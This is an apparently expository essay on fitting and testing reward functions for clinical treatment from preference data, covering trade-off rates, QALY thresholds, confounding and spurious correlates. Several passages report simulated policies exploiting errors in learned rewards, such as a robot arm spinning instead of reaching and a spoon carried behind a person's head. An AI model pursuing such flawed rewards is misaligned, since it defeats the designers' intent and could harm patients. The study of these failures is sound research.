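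This figure is sensitive to the simulator's survival estimates. If simulated survival under the higher dose had been 63%, the same returns would imply a rate of 2.5 points. An analyst should therefore use many more regimens than unknowns and repeat the calculation under different simulator assumptions. The rate also depends on both the reward and the patient population. At a hospital where low blood pressure is less often fatal, the same reward implies a different rate.

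Without a simulator, the analyst can match recorded patients who started in nearly the same condition but received different treatments. Confounding by indication can bias this comparison. If doctors gave the higher dose to patients who looked sicker in ways the database doesn't record, the estimated survival under that dose will be too low, and so will the estimated trade-off rate.

A reward that gives sensible scores hour by hour can still imply an absurd trade-off over a whole stay. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how this can happen when judges consider where the patient is heading as well as what happens within each excerpt. The fitted reward can then become the expected future value of each state, plus a constant.

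Suppose doctors prefer excerpts in which the patient is likely to survive, and the network learns to give each hour a reward equal to the chance of survival. A patient who has a 90% chance for 24 hours and then goes home gets a total reward of 21.6, while one who stays at 50% for 100 hours gets 50. The total counts the same chance of survival again every hour, even though each hour's reward looks reasonable. Comparing total rewards with outcomes would reveal the problem, because survivors who recovered quickly would have lower totals than patients who died slowly.

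### Tests that a reward can pass or fail

An exchange rate needs a panel's range for comparison. Some requirements are so basic that a reward should meet them whatever the panel thinks.

**Dominance.** If one treatment is at least as good as another on every outcome and better on one, it should score higher. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, used dominance to label simulated cancer treatments. An analyst can instead leave such pairs out of the training data and count how many the fitted reward gets wrong. In the earlier example where side effects and cost rose together, the reward with a weight of +0.15 on side effects matched all the labels but would fail this test. A reward that ignored cost would also fail, because it would score two treatments equally when they differ only in cost.

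In the **monotonicity** test, the analyst changes one outcome in small steps and checks that the score never moves the wrong way. A reward that passed at every point would also pass the dominance test, but no one can check every point. The dominance test covers realistic combinations of outcomes, while the monotonicity test shows where along the range a fault begins. For a vital sign, the score should instead rise until the value reaches the safe range and fall once the value exceeds it.

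**Sensitivity to the size of a benefit.** A network trained on coarse labels may give the same credit for a 1-point survival gain as for a 10-point gain. The test pairs one extra side effect with survival gains of different sizes. In the running example's formula, a 1-point gain is worth 0.08, too little to outweigh the side effect, while a 10-point gain is worth 0.80, which is enough. A learned reward fails the test if it favors the trade in both cases, or in neither, when the panel would accept only the larger gain.

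**Consistency around a cycle of trades.** In the running example, one side effect trades for 7.5 points of survival, and each point trades for $8,000. Together these give $60,000 per side effect, the same as trading the side effect for money directly. With a single score, the direct and indirect rates must agree at any set of outcomes. If small trades on a neural network disagree, the analyst has probably changed the patient or the starting outcomes between searches. For large trades, the rates may not multiply exactly if the reward is curved.

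The cycle test is more useful for checking the panel. Suppose its members say that avoiding a side effect is worth 3 points of survival, that a point is worth $8,000 and that avoiding the side effect is worth $60,000. The first two answers imply $24,000. No reward can match all three answers, so an analyst who reported that the reward "fails on cost" would be mistaking the panel's inconsistency for a fault in the reward. Pooled labels can be inconsistent in the same way. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's shortfall in prediction into two parts. The first arises because the model's internal representation loses distinctions between answers, and the second because no single score could fit the preferences. A larger network can reduce only the first part.

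### How cost enters a reward that has no cost input

Clinical rewards omit cost more often than any other outcome. Intensive care databases record vital signs and drugs, but billing data is kept in other systems, arrives weeks later and depends on who pays. *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu, Kamra and Liu, names cost as a goal but leaves it out of the experiments. The closest substitute in the paper is the number of blood purification operations given to simulated sepsis patients. Rewards learned from preferences led to 7% or 14.5% fewer operations, depending on how the researchers used the reward, and to slightly higher survival.

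A reward with no cost input can still favour cheaper care through length of stay. If each day in hospital lowers the return by 0.04 and costs $4,000, the reward behaves as if $1,000 were worth 0.01, as in the running example. But a longer stay also raises the risk of infection and keeps the patient from her family. The 0.04 may reflect the expense, the infections or the separation, and a hospital that treats it as a price could count the same harm twice when it adds a separate cost term.

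Drug choice is the other common way for cost to enter a reward. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a drug, so doctors rarely prescribe it. A reward fitted to their decisions will penalise the drug itself, and the penalty will remain after a cheap generic version appears. An analyst can check for this by swapping drugs with equivalent effects in otherwise identical records. If the score changes, and price is the main difference between the drugs, the reward probably contains a hidden cost term based on prices when the data were recorded.

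### Official prices for a year of health

Payers publish their own exchange rates, usually as a cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. In April 2026, NICE's standard range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY gained. This was the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. The standard range applies to technology appraisals, which assess new medicines and some other health technologies. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses £100,000–£300,000.

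Under the old range, as described in DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), NICE could recommend a medicine on cost alone only if its cost per QALY fell below the lower figure. Between the two figures, NICE also took into account factors such as uncertainty and innovation. Above the upper figure, it did not consider the medicine cost-effective.

Comparing the running example with these figures requires an assumption about how many QALYs a survivor gains. At $8,000 per percentage point, one additional five-year survivor is worth $800,000. The reward function therefore values a QALY at $80,000 if that survivor gains 10 QALYs, and at $40,000 if she gains 20. At an illustrative $1.30 to the pound, NICE's range is $32,500 to $45,500. Whether the reward function's value falls within that range depends on the patient's age and prognosis, which the formula leaves out. The price of a side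 effect is easier to judge. At NICE's rates, $60,000 would buy 1.3 to 1.8 QALYs, so that price is justified only if a severe side effect does as much harm as losing more than a year of full health. Permanent nerve damage might do that much harm, but a week of severe nausea hardly would.

There are good reasons not to treat the official range as the correct answer. In principle, it should reflect the health that other patients lose when money goes to a new medicine, but the old range was not based on measurements of that loss. The government decided to raise the range by £5,000, which did not require any change in patients' values, and announced the increase alongside a trade deal with the United States. NICE itself says that government should decide the level of health spending.

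The QALY also depends on people's preferences. NICE's preferred questionnaire, the EQ-5D, asks people about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. A formula based on the general public's judgments then turns the answers into one number. People who have lived with a side effect may judge it differently. NICE is preparing to adopt a new version of the formula, which could change a treatment's QALYs even if its effects and the threshold stay the same.

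A threshold is also the most a payer will normally spend per QALY. A doctor can't infer from it how one patient would weigh survival against nausea, and a rate calculated for the English health service may not suit a hospital with a different budget. It is most useful as a rough check on a reward's cost term. If that term implies a value of £2,000 or £2 million per QALY for an ordinary disease, the value needs an explanation.

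### Trade-offs in simulated chemotherapy

Chemotherapy has been a common test case because stronger doses both shrink the tumour and harm the patient. *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) uses a simple model in which a patient receives a monthly dose for six months. Tumour size and toxicity both change with the dose, and together they determine the risk of death. The reward was −60 for death and +15 for eliminating the tumour. A fall of at least 0.5 in tumour size or toxicity added 5, and a rise of at least 0.5 subtracted 5.

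The paper doesn't report the trade-offs implied by this reward, but they can be calculated. A month with no change and no risk scores 0. A treatment that kills the patient with probability p and otherwise eliminates the tumour scores 15(1 − p) − 60p on average, which is positive when p is below 20%. An agent maximising the reward over a single month would therefore accept a risk of death of almost 20% to eliminate the tumour, and up to 8.3% to avoid one rise in toxicity. The reward also fails the test of sensitivity to size, since a tumour that shrinks by 0.5 scores the same as one that shrinks by 1.5 without disappearing.

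In 200 new simulated patients per regimen, policies trained on this reward reached an average survival probability of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the best fixed dose. They also led to lower combined tumour size and toxicity than any fixed dose. But Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear how different reward numbers would change the treatment, so these results don't show that −60 was the right penalty.

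Fürnkranz and colleagues call that −60 "rather arbitrary" and replace the numbers with comparisons. They prefer any trajectory in which the patient survives to one in which she dies. If she survives in both, one is better only if its peak toxicity and final tumour size are both at least as low as the other's. If each is better on one measure, they don't rank the pair. To decide between two doses, they simulated ten pairs of trajectories and kept a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. The resulting policy had a significantly lower death rate than the fixed doses they tried or randomly chosen doses.

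The policy has to choose a dose, so this method still needs an exchange rate between tumour size and toxicity, which the simulator supplies through the risk of death. The death rate per month is proportional to exp(tumour size + toxicity), so one unit of either raises the risk by the same factor. In terms of current risk of death, anyone who prefers survival in this model is indifferent between a unit of tumour and a unit of toxicity, though a real patient might not be.

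Xu, Kamra and Liu used the same cancer model to compare hand-written rewards with neural network rewards learned from preference pairs. A program labelled the pairs according to a stated goal, so no clinician took part. The network scored tumour size, toxicity and dose, and the researchers linked its returns to survival on simulated trajectories. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Survival | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
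|---|---|---|
| Best fixed dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Best weighted sum found by search | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Learned from survival alone | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| Learned from survival, then tumour plus toxicity | 31.3% | 0.39 |

The learned rewards performed better, but their lead in survival over the weighted sum was smaller than the weighted sum's standard deviation between runs (3.4 points). Adding side effects to the goal also made little difference. This is expected in a simulator where tumour size and toxicity cause death, because a reward for survival already penalises both. In real chemotherapy, hair loss or numb fingers can matter a great deal to a patient without affecting survival, and a reward learned from survival alone would not account for them.

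Xu, Kamra and Liu plotted returns against outcomes for simulated patients. Patients who died had returns near zero, and survivors had much higher ones. Among survivors, the return fell as tumour size and toxicity rose. This shows that the reward ranked outcomes in the right order in the simulator. The plot doesn't show how much added toxicity would offset a given improvement in survival or tumour size, although one could calculate this from the same simulated trajectories.

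They conclude that it is hard to put survival first with a weighted sum. But they only tried weights of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for survival, tumour size and toxicity, so the weight on survival was at most eight times the weight on toxicity. A larger weight on survival might have worked better.

The way undecided pairs are labelled also affects the trade-off. Only about a fifth of the simulated pairs had a clear winner, and when the researchers discarded the rest, survival was poor. It rose above 30% once they labelled each undecided pair as an even split. An even split makes sense when both patients die. But if a pair is undecided because one treatment is less toxic and the other shrinks the tumour more, an even split trains the network to treat the two differences as equally valuable.

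Other simulations avoid stating a trade-off by measuring something else. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards* bases its rewards on doses, as partial substitutes for outcomes. An analyst would need to know how much harm each dose does before comparing such a reward with a patient's wishes. *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment* compares schedules by how long they delay the disease's progression. A patient choosing between two schedules would still have to decide how many weeks of delay would make up for the side effects.

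## How spurious correlates enter a reward, and how to find and remove them

A reward can trade off survival against side effects sensibly and still depend partly on something no clinician cares about, such as the hour at which a nurse drew blood. Such a feature is a spurious correlate, meaning that it predicts the preference labels in the data but is not a reason for the preference. In reward models that grade text, length and formatting are often spurious correlates. In patient records, spurious correlates mostly come from how hospitals decide whom to treat, whom to test and what to write down.

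### Reasons, companions and unrecorded causes

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) presents the problem as a causal diagram. In clinical terms, some recorded features are reasons for a preference, such as whether the patient survived. Other features only accompany those reasons, either because they share a cause or because of how the data were collected. The database may also omit some reasons, such as how much pain the patient was in. The judge's errors and biases also affect the label.

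A blood test at 4 am is a spurious correlate of death. Severe illness leads doctors to order tests at night and also makes death more likely, so night-time tests and deaths occur together, but moving the test to the afternoon would not help the patient.

An algorithm that fits a reward has only the recorded features and the labels. It can predict the labels well by using a feature that merely correlates with a genuine reason for them. It can also use a genuine reason in the wrong way, by fitting a relationship that holds only for the patients in the data. The antibiotic reward that kept rising as patients grew colder had this second fault, since temperature is a genuine reason.

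Spurious correlates are much harder to remove when the database is missing some of the reasons behind people's preferences. If it recorded every reason accurately and the reward had the right form, a large enough dataset would usually reduce a correlate's weight to about zero. When a reason is missing, its correlate becomes the best available substitute, and more data only makes the estimate of the correlate's weight more precise.

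### Confounding by indication

Confounding by indication can distort a reward. In an invented example, doctors give 200 patients either a high or a low dose of a drug, and the high dose goes mainly to severe cases.

| Patients | Good outcomes on high dose | Good outcomes on low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 51 of 100 (51%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

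The high dose is better for both severely and mildly ill patients, yet it looks much worse overall because most of the patients who received it were severely ill, and severely ill patients do badly on either dose.

Suppose an analyst turns these outcomes into preference pairs by matching a random high-dose patient with a random low-dose patient. The patient with the good outcome wins, and the analyst discards pairs in which both patients had the same outcome. The low-dose patient wins with probability 0.78 × 0.49 = 0.382 and the high-dose patient with probability 0.51 × 0.22 = 0.112, so the low dose wins 77% of the remaining pairs. A Bradley–Terry fit with the dose as its only input therefore gives the high dose a reward of log(0.112/0.382), or −1.23, relative to the low dose.

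If the analyst pairs only patients of the same severity, the fitted gap is +0.44 for severe patients and +0.75 for mild ones. The first reward scores the worse dose higher for every patient, yet it would still have a respectable held-out accuracy of 77% on new pairs of the original kind.

Asking clinicians to label the pairs does not necessarily help. A doctor who reads both records and answers "which patient did better?" will reproduce the same pattern. If she is asked "which treatment was better for that patient?" instead, she has a reason to allow for severity, but she can do so only if the record includes it.

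Similar distortions arise from which patients enter the dataset and when their follow-up starts. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* compares two resuscitation fluids, albumin and crystalloids. Because albumin costs more, patients who receive it are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis. Among patients on crystalloids, only the most severe cases have one. An analyst who selects patients by that code therefore compares albumin patients of mixed severity with very sick crystalloid patients, which makes albumin look better than it is.

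The same paper warns of immortal time bias, in which patients count as treated only if they lived long enough to receive the treatment. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die on the first day, and 40 of the remaining 80 receive a drug with no effect on the second. Ten of those 40 then die, as do 10 of the 40 who did not receive it. Survival is 30 of 40 (75%) among treated patients and 30 of 60 (50%) among untreated patients, who include the 20 who died on the first day, so a reward fitted to these outcomes would favour the drug.

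### Three cases from clinical prediction

The best-known clinical examples of spurious correlates come from models that predict an outcome rather than from rewards. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a simpler system that learned readable rules produced one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

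The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that protected them. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same rule. They could have corrected that fault, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

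Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with some two-variable terms to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the original study. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this.

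Laboratory tests provide a second example. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and compared the information in each test's result with the information in when the doctor ordered it. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so a test at 4 am suggests concern about the patient even when the result is normal.

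Merely having a test on record was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests, after allowing for age, sex and race. Having had the test usually went with lower survival, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests typical of routine check-ups, it went with higher survival. The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result for 118 of the 174 tests where either was useful.

The amount of data can also indicate how ill a patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who received anaesthesia and found that very ill patients had five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. An analyst who keeps only patients with plenty of measurements therefore selects sicker people. The timing of measurements can also be mistaken for a biological effect. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian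 medicine*, researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock, but at least part of it came from more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

In the third case, the model predicted the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' future healthcare costs. Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

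At the cut-off score for automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the simulated share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

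Measuring how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could not have exposed this problem, because it could predict costs very well and still estimate need poorly. On average, Black patients in the study cost 12% more per year than White patients but had 58% more active chronic illnesses. A reward learned from how much treatment patients received would have the same fault, since it would equate less care with less need.

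### Why the mechanism carries over to rewards

Fitting a reward to outcomes or preference labels works much like fitting a prediction model. In both cases, the algorithm keeps whatever helps predict the labels, whether or not it is a reason for them. But the hospital uses a reward differently from a prediction.

In slides from 2022, Caruana describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but needing repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthmatic patients under present care, and they do tend to survive. But a reward has to score treatments that those patients did not receive. According to the talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people with asthma have less risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

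A policy can also change some correlates to increase its reward. Suppose a reward penalises frequent blood tests because sick patients have more of them. A policy that can order tests will then get a higher reward by ordering fewer, and it may miss a deterioration. Missing values can cause a similar problem. In Caruana and colleagues' data, a blood urea value of 0 usually meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal, and the model predicted a lower risk for these patients. A reward that also treated 0 as low risk would be higher when the policy left the test out.

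No treatment policy can change whether a patient has asthma, so a fixed bonus for asthma in the score of a whole stay does not affect the choice between treatments. The bonus still does harm if the hospital uses the score to decide which of two patients gets an intensive care bed. The reward also does harm if it learns that asthmatic patients in particular do well at home, which could happen if the few who went home were barely ill.

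### Accurate rewards that trained bad policies

Tien and colleagues tested how much spurious correlates can harm a policy trained on the learned reward. They used three simulated tasks, each with a known true reward, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They recorded trajectories from an expert policy with varying amounts of random movement added, and a program labelled every pair of trajectories using the true reward.

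The largest training set contained 324 trajectories, which make 52,326 pairs. Tien and colleagues fitted a neural network to the preference labels for these pairs with the Bradley–Terry model and checked it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained policies on the learned reward and, for comparison, on the true one. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
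|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed despite successfully optimizing the learned rewards, so poor training does not explain the failures. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. In the feeding task, their scores were 277 and 124 on the learned reward, but −27 and 129 on the true reward.

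The feeding reward learned the wrong relationship because nearly every recorded trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a decrease in the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which reaches zero at the mouth and becomes negative behind it. The robot could therefore earn more reward by carrying the spoon past the person's face and behind the head. A reward fitted only to patients with low blood pressure could similarly favor higher pressure without limit.

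In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The training data contained a slight correlation between fast movement and high reward, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly affected the scores of the recorded movements, but once the policy could spin far faster than anything in the data, the speed term dominated the score.

Tien and colleagues call features that had no effect on the true reward distractors. Removing them helped greatly in the reaching task, where the policy got worse the more joint angles and speeds they left in. Removal did not help in the feeding task, where the main fault involved the distance to the mouth, a feature the reward needed.

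Label errors made the learned policies worse without necessarily lowering the reward's test accuracy. Tien and colleagues simulated judges who chose at random when two trajectories were close, gave less weight to earlier events, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The judges who chose at random between close trajectories mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, yet the resulting policies were much worse. One reward with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

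On the training data, a feeding reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but it was farther from the true reward on the states that the policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). A larger network showed the same pattern, so adding capacity can improve the fit on the training data and make it worse on other states.

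Hiding causal information did even more damage. In one version of the feeding task, robots trained on a learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network's inputs included everything relevant, but only 4% of the time when Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food. Without it, the network put more weight on the distance between the spoon and the mouth and on irrelevant joint movements, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden still succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from learning the reward without that information, not from the robot being unable to do the task without it.

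The scratching task failed for another reason. Success required the tool to touch the right place, move far enough and not press too hard, and the network never combined these conditions correctly, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had scratched. In a clinical reward, a designer might similarly supply "shock has resolved" as an input instead of having the network derive it from pressure, lactate and drug doses.

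More data sometimes helped. Feeding success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but scratching hardly improved. In a running task where the true reward depended mostly on speed, the two larger datasets produced rewards roughly aligned with the true reward.

These experiments used robots and simulated judges, so the success rates don't predict how often a clinical reward will fail. A robot arm can also reach unusual positions more freely than a system that chooses among a few doses can bring a patient into unusual conditions. But the experiments had advantages that hospitals lack, including tens of thousands of accurate labels and a true reward to check against. A hospital with no evidence except the 97% test accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the feeding reward.

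### Reward confusion in a fixed dataset

Hospitals often have to learn from old records and can't collect new behaviour. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid games to study spurious correlates in this setting, a problem they call reward confusion.

In three of the games, an agent must reach a goal while holding a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, and a network may learn to reward it. The agent can then earn the reward by stopping anywhere. In the other three games, the correlate is a position or a colour. For instance, the key that the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

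Their proposed remedy, called IMPEC, chooses which recorded trajectories people should judge.

1. Fit a neural network that keeps a range of plausible values for each of its weights.
2. Find the trajectory whose place in a ranking would reduce that uncertainty the most.
3. Ask a person to compare it with trajectories already in the ranking until its place is clear, allowing ties.
4. Derive a label for every pair that the new ranking determines, refit the network and repeat.

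Ranking 64 patient stays by repeated halving takes at most 321 comparisons but yields 2,016 labelled pairs. However, one wrong answer can put a stay in the wrong place and mislabel many pairs. The method also assumes that preferences form a consistent order, which the cycle of treatments A, B and C under strict priorities would violate.

With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average score from 12.9 to 18.1 in the simplest game and from 8.7 to 17.7 in a game with lava. It made little difference in the key game, and every method did poorly in a game about finding the right door. Each result comes from only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The averages mostly reflect how many runs learned the spurious goal. Two other methods that chose informative pairs were often no better than ordinary preference learning, so choosing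 comparisons by uncertainty is not enough.

No selection method can separate two features that always occur together in the records, as side effects and cost did earlier. Moving obstacles in one of the games help separate such features, because an obstacle sometimes stops the agent in the wrong place, and the water settles there too. In a hospital, unusual cases may help in the same way, such as a stable patient who had a blood test at 4 am only because the ward was busy.

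### Tests for spurious correlates

An analyst who suspects a feature can edit it in a record and see whether the reward changes, as in the test with a missing lactate value. For example, moving a patient's blood test from 4 pm to 4 am should not change the reward. If it does, the size of the change matters. In the running example, treatment B scores 0.28 higher than A, so a change of 0.3 from the test time alone could reverse a similar choice.

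*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a similar experiment in which health professionals receive two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. If the recommendations match, the name isn't the source of bias. But Kusner and Loftus warn that few parts of a complex concept like ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so experiments like this can underestimate discrimination. Severity is also hard to change in a patient's record because it affects the ward, the hour of each test, the number of tests and the wording of the notes. As with occlusion, editing only one of these may barely change the reward, so editing them together is a stronger test.

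Comparing edited records can't reveal a fault in the label. Two patients who differ only in race might receive the same predicted cost, and cost would still be a poor measure of how much care they need.

Shuffling labels tests the whole procedure instead of one feature. In the simplest version, the analyst randomly reassigns outcomes to patients, forms new pairs and fits the reward again. Its accuracy on pairs of unseen patients should be about 50%. Higher accuracy suggests information is leaking, perhaps because the same patients appear in both training and test pairs. Passing this test is not evidence against confounding, because shuffling also removes the connection between outcomes and severity.

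Shuffling outcomes within severity groups is more informative. In the dose example, 38 of the 100 severe patients and 91 of the 100 mild ones had good outcomes. Shuffling within each group removes any effect of the dose, but the expected rate of good outcomes is 49% on the high dose and 80% on the low dose, because most severe patients are still on the high dose. A reward that favours the low dose would predict 81% of decided pairs correctly, slightly more than the 77% it predicted with the real outcomes. Its accuracy therefore came from severity, not from any benefit of the low dose.

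This version would suit Tan and colleagues' graded discharge summaries, where the same confounding is likely. But it can miss differences in severity within each group, because the shuffle removes them along with any treatment effect.

A third test applies the reward to another hospital, where local habits may differ. For example, hospitals routinely collect blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds, and a hospital with a different schedule would have a different pattern of test times. In the dose example, suppose a second hospital has equal numbers of severe and mild patients and chooses doses without regard to severity. There, 67.5% of patients on the high dose and 60% on the low dose would have good outcomes. The reward that favours the low dose would correctly predict only 42% of decided pairs, compared with 77% at the first hospital.

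The test works only if the correlation is absent at the second hospital. If that hospital also gives high doses mainly to the sickest patients, the faulty reward will pass. Hospitals everywhere may treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia aggressively, so many such tests could miss the asthma pattern. A failure also doesn't prove that the reward is faulty, because the second hospital's judges may have different values.

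### Repairs and what they can miss

Removing the suspect input worked for the reaching robot, and it makes sense for inputs that could never be a reason for a preference, such as the hour of a blood test. But it may not be enough, because other inputs may carry the same information. Caruana and colleagues' model also included chronic lung disease and wheezing, so removing asthma could leave some of the asthma pattern in place.

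Filling in missing values doesn't necessarily hide the pattern of testing either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that estimates missing laboratory values and then predicts complications. Some information about which tests doctors had ordered still reached the second step, and the researchers ran control analyses to measure its contribution.

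Removing an input that is a genuine reason for a preference can make the reward worse, as happened with the feeding robot when the researchers hid the food. In the dose example, a reward learned without severity can only rate the low dose as better, yet severity is especially tempting to remove because it is strongly associated with both the dose and the outcome.

In a readable reward, the analyst can instead edit the faulty part. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. With the term at zero, asthmatic patients are still treated as having average risk, while redrawing it requires a number that can't be estimated from the data. Caruana and colleagues also considered recording every asthmatic patient as a death, but this would confuse receiving intensive care with dying.

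New comparisons can supply the missing evidence if they separate the reason for a choice from the feature that accompanies it, as the new drug did for side effects and cost. In the dose example, the analyst would ask about both a severe patient and a mild patient on each dose. The number of new comparisons needed depends on the precision required. Suppose a recovery and a calm test schedule always occur together in 1,000 old pairs, and 80% of judges choose the option that has both. The analyst then collects new pairs in which one option has the recovery and the other has the calm schedule.

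If only recovery matters, about 80% of judges will choose the recovery in the new pairs as well. With 20 such judgments, the weight on the schedule could be anywhere from about −0.55 to +0.55. With 200, it could be anywhere from about −0.17 to +0.17. Another 10,000 pairs of the old kind would barely change either range.

Tien and colleagues tried to find these pairs automatically by collecting comparisons from the policy's own behaviour. They repeatedly sampled ten new trajectories, labelled them against each other and against the old ones, and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low and the policy was still poor. Penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training data made performance even worse, because the policy exploited the penalty too. A doctor who looks at the new behaviour and asks a specific question about it might do better,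 but the experiment did not test that.

Causal adjustment tries to remove the effect of severity from the existing data by calculation. For the dose example, the analyst computes the rate of good outcomes within each severity group and averages these rates in the same proportions for both doses. This gives (40% + 95%)/2 = 67.5% for the high dose and (30% + 90%)/2 = 60% for the low dose. Weighting the patients gives the same answer. One severe patient in five received the low dose, so each of those patients counts five times, while each severe patient on the high dose counts 1.25 times.

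The adjustment should use only information from before the treatment. If the high dose works by raising blood pressure, comparing patients with the same blood pressure afterwards would remove the benefit the analyst wants to measure.

Errors in recorded severity can also make the adjusted comparison wrong. Suppose the database puts 10% of patients in the wrong severity group, regardless of their dose. Among patients recorded as severe, good outcomes would be 41% on the high dose and 48% on the low dose. Among those recorded as mild, they would be 78% and 88%. The low dose now looks better in both groups, and the adjusted rates are 60% for the high dose and 68% for the low dose. In this example, an error rate of about 4% is enough to cancel the apparent advantage of the high dose.

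Since nobody knows the true error rate, the analyst should repeat the adjustment under several assumed rates and report where the conclusion changes. Kusner and Loftus recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for causes that researchers can't observe. If doctors think 4% is a realistic error rate, the records aren't enough to determine which dose the reward should favour.

A spurious correlate may be useful at this stage. The hour of a blood test reflects how worried the doctor was, which the severity score may not capture. An analyst can use the hour to match patients who were about equally ill before treatment, while leaving it out of the reward. Agniel and colleagues similarly argue that hospital processes can reveal something about a patient's health if researchers model them explicitly.

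Adjustment also requires patients of each type who received each treatment. If nearly every asthmatic patient with pneumonia went to intensive care, weighting the few who went home would make the estimate depend on a handful of unusual cases. If none went home, the records contain no evidence about how they would have fared at home, and the reward for sending them home has to come from medical knowledge.

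## Testing a reward by the treatment it recommends

A careful search for spurious correlates can still leave errors in a reward, and training makes those errors matter more. Training steers a policy toward the treatments and patient states that score highest, and some of them score highly only because of errors in the reward, as with the robot arm that spun instead of reaching its target. An error that affects one recorded patient in a thousand can then determine everyone's treatment. Analysts therefore also need to test the treatment that a reward leads to.

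### Regret and held-out accuracy

Regret measures how much is lost by training on the learned reward instead of the true one:

regret = J(best policy) − J(policy trained on the learned reward)

where J is a policy's average return under the true reward. In the following invented example, a doctor chooses one of three doses.

| Dose | Share of records | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
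| Low | 29% | 4 | 4 |
| Usual | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| Very high | 1% | −10 | 6 |

The learned reward is wrong only about the very high dose, so its average error over the records is 0.01 × 16 = 0.16. If judges compare random patients who received different doses and always follow the true reward, the learned reward predicts 95% of their choices. But a policy trained on the learned reward gives everyone the very high dose, which gives a regret of 15, the largest possible. If only one patient in 1,000 had received that dose, accuracy would rise to 99.5% and the regret would still be 15.

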